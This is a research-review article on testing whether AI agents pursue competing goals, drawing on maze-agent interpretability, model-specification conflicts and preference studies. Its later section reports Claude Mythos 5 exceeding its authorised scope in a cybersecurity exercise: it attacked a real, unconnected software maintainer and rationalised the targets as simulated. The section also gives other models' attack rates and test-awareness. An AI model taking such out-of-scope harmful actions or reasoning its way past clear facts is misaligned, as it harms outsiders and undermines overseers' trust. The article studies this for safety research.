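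A model with several goals can predict behavior well even if those goals are subgoals of one task. The four phases that Sheng and colleagues found in the robot recordings were approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. These are mostly stages of a single job. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each "behavioural mode" its own reward function, and a mode can represent a different strategy for the same task.

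The table shows how each explanation would probably fare against the four criteria.

| Explanation | Competent alone | Irrelevant features decide | Separate changes possible | Two goals predict better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal with a trade-off | yes | no | perhaps | no |
| One goal with subgoals | perhaps | no | perhaps | perhaps |
| A false belief | yes | perhaps | perhaps | perhaps |
| Poor planning | no | perhaps | no | no |
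| Competing goals | yes | usually | yes | yes |

A false belief is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out because behavior caused by one could pass all four tests. A mouse that has learned to expect cheese in the corner will go there competently, and some irrelevant feature may trigger the expectation. The most direct further test is to make both the cheese and the empty corner clearly visible. If the mouse still goes to the corner in maze after maze, it either believes the cheese is there despite what it sees or is pursuing the corner for its own sake. To tell which, a researcher could look inside the network for a prediction of cheese in the corner, remove it, and see whether the mouse still goes there.

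## Testing for competing goals inside the network

To find out whether they can alter each of an agent's pursuits separately, researchers can intervene on the network in four steps:

1. Find situations where the candidate goals call for different moves.
2. Find internal activity that tracks each target, such as numbers that change when the cheese moves.
3. Replace or edit that activity while the network is running.
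4. Check whether one pursuit changes while the other survives, and compare the result with edits to randomly chosen activity.

Researchers have to test the removal of each signal separately. Removing the cheese signal should leave the mouse walking to the corner, and removing the corner signal should leave it walking to the cheese. If they remove only the cheese signal, they can't rule out that the corner is just where the mouse goes when it sees no cheese.

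Mini and colleagues carried out much of this procedure on a real maze-solving network in 2023. To their knowledge, nobody had located a goal inside a trained policy network of this size before.

### How training left room for two goals

Langosco and colleagues had trained the network, which has 3.5 million parameters and no memory. In every training maze, the cheese was somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. Reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode.

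For most of each maze, heading for the corner and heading for the cheese required the same moves. The two routes differed only in the last few steps, where a mouse that ignored the cheese would often miss it. A mouse could therefore do well by heading for the corner from far away and for the cheese once it was close. In this way, goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, can leave an agent with an extra goal alongside the intended one.

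Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks with cheese regions ranging from 1 × 1 to 15 × 15 squares. Mini and colleagues found that the two networks with the smallest regions never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Networks with larger regions reached randomly placed cheese more often, but location still influenced them unless the region was quite large. A network can evidently keep following a proxy even when the proxy predicts the reward imperfectly.

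Langosco and colleagues saw something similar in a maze with keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each opening used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. They suggest that agents may learn such proxy goals because they are simpler than the intended objective or offer more frequent feedback.

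Training can also discourage agents from learning proxy goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that goal misgeneralization becomes less common when training focuses on situations where the agent falls far short of the best possible reward. In these situations, pursuing the proxy tends not to achieve the real goal. This kind of training could provide control agents with a single goal for the tests below.

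### Predicting the mouse's choice

Mini and colleagues ran the mouse in 10,000 mazes with the cheese placed anywhere. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese was outside its training region and the maze had a *decision square*, where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate.

The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so someone who always predicted "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time, which removes about 38% of the errors. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was greater:

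- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The first distance mattered most. Removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others left it above 81%. The choice therefore depends on the maze, especially on how far the cheese is from where it used to be.

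The third distance, measured in a straight line, helps show whether irrelevant features decide the choice. Only the number of steps affects how soon the mouse gets its reward, so a mouse that simply maximised reward would ignore straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. But the evidence is weak, because step count and straight-line distance are strongly correlated (0.886) and dropping straight-line distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. In a smaller analysis of 13 networks, a greater straight-line distance made cheese-seeking less likely in nine, had no effect in three and made it more likely in one. Comparing pairs of mazes with the same step counts but different straight-line distances would be a clearer test.

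### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network is a layer of 32,768 numbers, divided into 128 *channels*. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in which the high values moved with the cheese. This duplication is not a fault in the network, although 11 rules doing one job would count as redundancy in an expert system.

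To test whether the mouse uses these channels, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the activity of the 11 channels with their activity from a second maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should affect the mouse's move only when the cheese is in a different place in the second maze. Across 200 mazes, the most probable move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place.

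We would not expect the first figure to be 100%, because the same move can lead to both cheese locations. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information, or that mixing activity from two mazes disturbs the network.

In a separate check on 30 mazes, the researchers also swapped 11 randomly chosen channels. The table shows the average change in the probabilities of the mouse's moves.

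| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location differed. The changes are small partly because they are averaged over every open square, including many where the mouse has only one sensible move.

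The result most relevant to competing goals is that, in individual examples, the mouse usually went to the top-right corner when the new activity came from a maze with the cheese at the bottom right. It stopped pursuing the real cheese but could still find its way to the corner, as the first half of the test requires.

### The limits of steering

Mini and colleagues also edited the channels by hand. When they set a single number in channel 55 to 5.5, the mouse often walked to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. They scored each target square by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the shortest path to it:

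score = (π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ | sₜ))^(1/t),

where t is the number of steps. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are scores per step and not success rates. If a square ten steps away has a score of 0.695, the mouse will walk straight there only 0.695¹⁰ = 2.6% of the time, although it may also arrive after a few detours.

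The edits worked less well for squares far from the usual route to the top right. Real cheese attracted the mouse to a square more strongly than any edit did, so other parts of the network must also carry the cheese's location.

Another method adds or subtracts a whole pattern of activity. The *cheese vector* is the layer's activity with cheese in the maze minus its activity in the same maze without cheese. The *corner vector* is the activity in a maze altered so that the mouse can reach a point higher up in the top right, minus the activity in the original maze. The researchers tested both in 100 mazes:

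| Edit | Effect at the decision square |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | The mouse is much less likely to step towards the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No effect on steps towards the cheese |
| Add the corner vector | The mouse is more likely to step towards the corner |
| Subtract the corner vector | The mouse is no less likely to step towards the corner |

In one example, subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector made the agent pursue the cheese less and the corner more. The test is still only half met, however, because subtracting the corner vector did not suppress the pursuit of the corner.

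A later experiment came closer to separating the two pursuits. One channel near the end of the same network is highly active when the mouse is about to go up. High activity almost always means that the cheese is up when the cheese is in its training region, but when the cheese is elsewhere, it often means that the corner is up, and the mouse usually goes up anyway. When a researcher switched this channel off in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, the mouse found the cheese in 52% of them instead of 40%. This weakened the mouse's tendency to go to the corner, but the channel represents a direction, and the mouse relies on it to pursue both the corner and the cheese. So even in this network, the two pursuits seem to share parts by the time the mouse chooses a move.

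### Other explanations for the maze results

The 11 channels may encode where the cheese is without encoding any attraction to it. A mouse with only one goal would need that information too. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. This suggests that subtracting the vector mostly stops the network from detecting cheese at that spot. The mouse also sometimes ignored an edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, so something else must determine whether it acts on the information.

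To tell whether activity encodes the cheese's location or the mouse's attraction to it, a researcher could train a mouse in mazes where cheese earns a reward on a grey floor and a penalty on a red one. Activity that encodes location should be the same on both floors, while activity that encodes attraction should differ. Copying the attraction activity from a grey maze to a red one should make the mouse approach cheese that it would normally avoid.

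A single weighted score could also explain the mouse's choices. Suppose cheese is worth 10 and the corner is worth 6, each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9, and the mouse chooses the higher value. It will then go to the cheese unless the cheese is at least five steps farther away than the corner. The scores that Brown and Young fitted to their agents work in a similar way. The probability of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

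P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

A further model scored each object by its colour and shape, using ten numbers to describe each agent's preferences. The networks had 4.8 million trainable parameters.

An edit that weakened the cheese's attraction without hiding the cheese could test this explanation. If the agent uses a single weighted score, the edit should be equivalent to moving the cheese the same number of steps farther away in every maze. In the example above, halving the cheese's value is equivalent to adding about 6.6 steps. If the edit were equivalent to adding six or seven steps in some mazes but had no effect in others, a switch between two goals would explain the results better.

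Even if the mouse uses one score, we would still have to explain why the corner has any value, since only the cheese earned a reward. Whether to call this one goal or two is partly a matter of definition. Either way, the mouse goes to an empty corner while the cheese is elsewhere in the maze, and this behaviour is why competing goals are a concern.

The corner could also be a subgoal on the way to the cheese. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this on a maze network from the same family. They first confirmed that the mouse headed for the corner when there was no cheese. In one maze where the way to the corner led left, the mouse went left with 96% probability, so it was not simply in the habit of going up.

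Trim and Grayston then put the mouse in the top-right corner, with the cheese at the bottom left. A mouse that used the corner as a subgoal should now set off for the cheese, but it moved down with a probability of about 51% and left, towards the cheese, with a probability below 10%. This result also counts against the explanation that the mouse falsely believes the cheese is in the corner, since it was already there. However, they report only one maze for this test, and the mouse may be bad at finding cheese so far from its training region.

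### Edits that work for the wrong reason

An edit to a network's activity can produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the network does not normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common editing methods often push activity outside its natural range, which is sometimes harmless but can also give a false picture of how the network works.

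Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured the problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all ordinary test sentences, so the models behaved as before, but an edit could activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to determine which of about 1.4 million edits had depended on them.

Checking that the edited activity stays close to natural activity did not rule out edits that relied on a hidden pathway. When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", successful edits that relied on such a pathway were often closer to natural activity than other successful edits, by the two measures used in earlier work.

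Liu and Chen propose a different check, which repeats the edit but restricts later neurons to the values they take in ordinary runs with the same output. If the effect disappears, it depended on unnatural activity. The check worked well when a hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of their values was unusual.

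Before the researchers added anything, the problem affected at most 0.8% of successful edits in three of the models. In the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, it affected about 30% of successful edits of one type on a grammar task. The researchers had designed that type of edit to avoid the model's usual pathway.

The same check could be useful for the maze network. After setting a number in channel 55 to 5.5, a researcher could restrict the later layers to values recorded when real cheese led to the same move. Swapping activity between mazes is less of a concern because each channel's values then come from a real maze. Even so, no single real maze may produce that combination of values.

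An edit can also work through the network's normal pathways without revealing a goal. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) describes an agent that learned to cross a small grid to a goal square by either an upper or a lower route. It took the upper route 43% of the time. The researchers worked out how small changes in the network's activity would affect the probability of each action, and combined the changes that favoured the upper route into a single edit. The agent then took the upper route 82% of the time. A similar edit for the lower route raised its use from 57% to 83%. The agent had only one goal and two ways of reaching it, so steering it to a route did not show that the route was a goal.

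*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that editing a game-playing agent's internal plan changed its behaviour over whole episodes. An agent can change its plan without changing its goal, so a researcher also has to check where the agent ends up.

Poupart and colleagues found that some common steering methods barely affected the agent's route. These methods compare network activity between runs that took one route and runs that took the other. At the fork, a network without memory has the same activity in both kinds of run, so the difference is zero. Differences appear only after the agent has chosen, and they reflect its location rather than its reason for choosing that route.

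For the same reason, comparing the network's activity at a decision square before trips to the cheese and before trips to the corner would show no difference if the picture was the same. The cheese vector avoids this problem because it is calculated from two different pictures, one with cheese and one without.

### An agent whose targets share channels

A network studied in 2026 is arranged differently from the 11 cheese channels. Its agent had to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, and then reach a gem. After training, the researcher put the agent in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first in 93% of trials.

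To look for separate parts, the researcher recorded the network's activity during the same walk down a corridor, with a different one of the four objects at the end each time. The same channels responded to all four. In two of the layers, the channels' average activity rose and fell almost in parallel across objects (correlations of 0.96 and 0.93), differing mainly in level.

Changing this level changed the agent's target. When the researcher added 4.8 to every number in one layer, the agent took the green key first in 94% of trials. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first in 52%. In an earlier layer, adding just 0.3 raised the red key's share to 75%. There was no obvious way to predict which object the agent would target after a given shift.

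The researcher proposes that strongly negative activity marks the places the agent still has to visit. As the agent collects each object, the activity around it rises towards zero. Adding a positive constant everywhere therefore makes the network's activity resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. This does not fully explain why a downward shift leads to the red key.

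To test the explanation, the researcher set the activity for three arms of the maze to zero. The agent went to the fourth arm in every trial. In further tests, the researcher moved the objects around, and the agent avoided the zeroed arms whatever they contained, so the edit acted on places rather than objects.

The researcher warns that a uniform shift may redirect the agent through a mechanism it does not normally use. Many edits to single locations also needed values more extreme than 99.9% of those in normal runs. Zero is within the normal range, so the experiment with the three arms is better evidence of how the network works. All these results come from one small network in one game, mostly from a single point in its training.

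The keys may not be competing goals. They were steps towards the gem in training, so the preference for the blue key may be a subgoal that persists after it has stopped being useful. But an agent with two goals could have the same shared channels. A researcher looking for a part that tracks only the blue key would not find one, and suppressing the shared channels might disrupt all four pursuits, which could look like evidence of a single goal. Competing goals therefore do not need separate parts. The test is whether some edit can change one pursuit and leave the other intact, and that edit may have to change the level of activity in shared channels.

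### When a search finds nothing

Other searches have found no sign of a goal in a network's activity. The study *can we change the goals of a toy rl agent* examined an agent that gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters in a survival game. The researcher trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to detect from the network's activity which of several possible goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the agent's raw observation, so the researcher found no sign of a goal in the network beyond what was already visible in the game. Adding the patterns the probes had learned to the network's activity also did not redirect the agent.

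Editing the network's weights, the adjustable numbers set by training, worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent for single tasks, such as hunting cows, and then transplanted some of the retrained weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of about 5 million weights was enough to make the original do as well as the retrained copy. The researcher thinks this may have strengthened reflexes that the agent already had. However, the retraining could also have created the goal, so the transplant does not show that the original agent had it.

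Arghal and colleagues had an even clearer null result with their language-model agent. They took activity from runs in which the goal or the agent was in a different position and copied it into one layer at a time. This did not change the agent's action in any of 456 runs. The action also stayed the same in 144 control runs, as it was supposed to, but this is not informative because the edits never changed the action in the other runs either.

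The agent usually reached its goal square, so it must have used information about where the square was. The null result most likely occurred because this information is spread over several layers or positions, so changing one layer is not enough. A search for a second goal could fail for the same reason.

If a search of an agent's network finds only one goal, researchers can run the same search on a control agent known to have two. If the search finds both goals in the control, its failure to find a second goal in the original agent is some evidence that there isn't one. If it misses a goal in the control as well, that failure is almost no evidence either way.

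## Contradictory rules in language-model agents

Most AI agents now in use run on language models, networks that read a text and predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word). The text is the agent's situation, and may contain the user's request, the developer's instructions, the results of earlier actions and the model's own notes. The agent acts by writing more text, such as an answer or a command for another program. It usually picks each token at random according to the predicted probabilities, so the same text can lead to different actions.

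Such situations are hard to describe with a few features like the distance to the cheese. In research on language models, a "rule" can mean any of four things:

- a pattern in the network's internal activity, in which one part of a text makes a certain continuation more or less likely
- an instruction that people write for the model
- a principle that the model states when someone asks
- a preference implied by the model's choices between outcomes

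### Rules inside attention heads

The *attention heads* of a language model carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head divides its attention among the current token and the earlier ones, in shares that add up to 1. The larger a token's share, the more it influences the head's output.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extracted rules from the attention heads of GPT-2 small. They used *sparse autoencoders*, extra networks that split a model's activity into thousands of *features*. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as Canadian cities. The researchers then looked for three kinds of rule:

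- *Promoting rules*: if a Canadian city appears earlier and the current word is "speaks", "English" becomes more likely.
- *Suppressing rules*: if "Montreal" appears earlier and the current word is "speaks", "English" becomes less likely.
- *Counting rules*: a feature becomes active only if one word appears often enough, or more often than another.

Montreal is a Canadian city, so a sentence about what somebody there speaks meets the conditions of both the promoting and the suppressing rule.

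In GPT-2, for example, one feature becomes active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". It is much less active if the address contains "twitter". Two numbers describe the effect of each earlier token. The attention score measures how strongly "com" attends to that token, and the value score measures how much the token then raises the feature's activity.

| Earlier token | Attention score | Value score |
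|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| "twitter" | 0.097 | −0.007 |

The value score of "twitter" is barely negative, so the word lowers the feature's activity mainly by taking attention away from "://". For example, if "://" gets 60% of the attention in an ordinary address, but only 20% when "twitter" takes 40%, the combined contribution falls from 0.6 × 0.119 = 0.071 to 0.2 × 0.119 − 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.021. About 94% of that drop comes from the lost attention. Together, the two rules make the feature respond to web addresses other than Twitter's, so they work like a general rule and its exception.

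Suppressing rules are common. The paper reports them for over a quarter of first-layer features in one passage and over a third in another. Elsewhere it reports them for a majority of features, apparently across all layers. The researchers confirmed the effect in the first layer by adding copies of the suppressing word to the start of texts. Each extra copy lowered the feature's activity further.

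Promoting rules may look more accurate than they are. Around 100 of them describe most features well, but the researchers tested them on the texts that activated a feature most strongly and on random texts that did not activate it. Random texts seldom contain near misses such as a Twitter address, so a promoting rule can score well even if it is wrong wherever a suppressing rule also applies.

Rules that push in opposite directions do not amount to a conflict of goals, because their conclusions concern the activity of a feature rather than an outcome in the world. They may also be parts of a single calculation. For example, Friedman and colleagues mention an earlier construction in which an attention head checks whether parentheses balance by comparing the numbers of opening and closing ones, which requires the two kinds to push in opposite directions.

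To show competing goals, researchers would have to trace one group of rules to actions that lead to one outcome and another group to actions that lead to a different one, and also change each group separately. The GPT-2 rules fall far short of this evidence because they describe one attention head at a time and leave out the layers between the attention layers.

### Rules written for the model

Developers often guide training with a *model specification*, a document that sets out how a model should behave. Like the rule base of an expert system, this document can contradict itself before developers train any model with it.

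In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such contradictions. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Doing the task as asked conflicts with giving sound business advice. The researchers also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one of the values.

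Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). Disagreement was measured by calculating the standard deviation of the scores for each of the two values and taking the larger. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when half the models score 6 and half score 3. More than 70,000 of the 300,000 requests divided most of the models substantially.

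The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, using three language models as judges. The judges found that all five answers broke the specification in 0.7% of the cases where the models disagreed least and 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most. If five very different answers all break the specification, there may be no answer that satisfies it. For example, one principle requires the models to assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict dangerous information. If a request could come from a researcher or from someone planning harm, answering may break the safety principles and refusing may break the principle about good intentions.

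The five failures suggest a contradiction but don't prove one. By Wurm's definition, a set of rules is contradictory only if nothing could obey all of them, and the five models might share a fault that another model would avoid. A more direct test would be to search for an answer that passes. Finding one would show that the specification can be satisfied for that request.

The judges also often disagreed with each other. Each pair gave the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa across the judges was 0.42, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The 9.7% figure counts an answer as faulty only if a majority of judges objected. Counting every answer that at least one judge objected to raises it to 49.4%. Written principles leave room for interpretation, so the number of contradictions found depends heavily on who reads them.

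Models can behave consistently even when their specification contains a contradiction. For example, all of the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Refusing fits the specification's emphasis on factual accuracy but, according to Zhang and colleagues, breaches the principle that models should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

Disagreement between models isn't evidence of competing goals within any one of them. The study compared different models, not repeated answers from the same model. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency, which suggests that each had fairly steady priorities.

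A contradictory specification could still cause competing goals, because it can lead to training that rewards different behaviour in similar cases. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model with the original specification and another with a version that resolves the contradiction, then compare how consistently the two copies behave. If the contradictory instructions are in the text that the agent reads, the test is easier because researchers can correct the instructions and run the same model again. If the conflict in the agent's behaviour disappears, the instructions were responsible, and the conflict provides little evidence about what the model learned.

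### Rules the model states and rules it follows

A model can also state a rule and then break it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found an example after an incident in its own testing in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it attacked a software maintainer unconnected to the exercise. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

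During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much this mattered by replaying the incident with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of an agent's work with a summary so the model can continue. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it about the attack.

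With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But clarifications did not make it attack less often. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The inconsistency is between two related situations, not between two outputs for the same input, because the question and the task were different texts. It resembles a mouse finding the cheese in a maze but missing it when the maze is turned. The fall from 25 runs to 3 shows that the model was using the summary. A direct ban usually stopped the attack, but facts from which the model could work out that the attack was wrong did not.

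The model may have two goals, finishing the exercise and avoiding harm to people, with the first prevailing during a long task. But a single goal of completing whatever task it has been given would also fit. With that goal, the model would answer a question about harm correctly because answering is the task, and would attack during the exercise because attacking completes it.

Another possible explanation is a false belief, since Mythos 5 often claimed that the maintainer was simulated. However, the researchers found signs that the task was shaping this belief. They catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In one common argument, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files.

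Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that made the attack seem acceptable. Ordinary reasoning mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability does not explain them. In the runs with 16 clarifications, it became more likely as the task went on to say that the maintainer was simulated.

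Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they say this is hard to establish. In a September 2026 analysis of similar incidents, Anthropic also described biased reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task". Both accounts fit better with a single goal that distorts the model's beliefs than with two competing goals.

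The model may also fail to consider harm until somebody asks about it. Explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Searching the network's activity could help test whether the model is failing to consider harm. If information about harm to a real person is present but has no influence while the model attacks, inattention is a poor explanation.

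Six of the seven models tested, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their statements and their actions.

In a broader evaluation, the researchers tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model reached the last stage of an attack on an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason in its written reasoning.

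| Model | Reached the last stage | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

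A rule extractor given only these final outcomes would produce the same rules for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, since neither ever completed an attack. Their reasoning suggests that they follow different rules and that GPT-5.5 might attack if attacking were easier. This inference depends on the written reasoning, which may not reflect what determined the models' actions.

Rules extracted from such tests may also omit an important condition, whether the model suspects that it is being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. More recent Anthropic models considered this much more often, so their lower attack rates might not carry over to situations that don't look like tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is similarly hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

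### Choices between outcomes

Another way to look for conflict is to ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers and check whether its answers fit a single ranking. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 23 language models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. Each model had to reply with only "A" or "B".

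The researchers fitted a *utility* to each outcome, a number for how much the model values it. To allow for inconsistent answers, they treated the utility of outcome x as varying randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model chooses x about 76% of the time. Under this formula, the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time, so a good fit means that one ranking accounts for most of the choices.

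The largest models fitted well. Their stated preferences contained few contradictions, as measured by preference cycles: fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Still, 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so even a rate of 0.5% would imply about 100,000 cycles. Larger models also had more definite preferences and answered more consistently when the researchers varied how a question was presented.

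The method may hide some inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues presented pairs in both orders and pooled the answers, which stops a general bias toward option "A" from looking like a preference for an outcome. But if a model chooses the parrot 95% of the time when it comes first and 25% when it comes second, the pooled figure is 60%. That looks like a mild preference for the parrot, although the order affects the choice more than the outcomes do. Reporting the two orders separately would show the effect of order.

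Rewording the outcomes would be a further test. If rewording reverses choices only between outcomes with similar utilities, near-ties are the likely cause. If it shifts many choices in the same direction, even between outcomes with very different utilities, the wording may be activating a different set of priorities. For example, mentioning prices might make a model favour the cheaper option throughout. But this could happen without a second goal if the model treated the mention of prices as evidence of what the user wanted.

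A consistent ranking doesn't rule out competing goals either, because a model that switches between two rankings may produce no cycles in its majority choices. These choices are also answers to questions, and Mythos 5's answers about harm poorly predicted what it did during a task.

### Random variation and competing goals

Language-model agents often behave differently when they repeat the same task, and it is tempting to read this as a struggle between goals. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent and how much is random. *Bias* is the part of the error that remains when one averages over many runs, and *variance* is the part that changes from run to run. They define *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance. For squared errors, this is

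error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose a user asks an agent to order 100 boxes, and the agent repeats the task many times. The table compares four imaginary agents. If an agent has more than one possible order, it places each one equally often.

| Agent | Boxes ordered | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always orders too many | 110 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
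| Makes random mistakes | 85, 95, 105 or 115 | 0 | 125 | 100% |
| Switches between saving money and avoiding shortages | 90 or 110 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Switches between obeying the user and avoiding shortages | 100 or 120 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

An agent that makes random mistakes has the same error-incoherence as one that switches between two goals, so variation alone is not evidence of a second goal. Even if an agent has the same goal each time, random token sampling can make it act differently, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

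Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and leading models they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments. Contradictory rules extracted from long runs may therefore be more influenced by chance than those from short runs, so researchers need to repeat long runs more times before treating such rules as evidence about goals.

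An agent with competing goals may still act the same way in every run, because the same goal may determine its action each time in a given situation. Mythos 5 continued its attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, so random variation cannot explain why its actions conflicted with its statements. But that consistency fits two goals and a single goal of completing the task equally well.

The pattern of the errors is more informative than their amount. A researcher can run an agent many times from exactly the same text and group the runs by outcome. If the agent that orders boxes has two goals, its orders should cluster around 90 and 110, and its other actions should fit the order. It might look for discounts when it orders 90 and check delivery times when it orders 110. If the orders are scattered and its other actions don't vary with them, random error is the simpler explanation.
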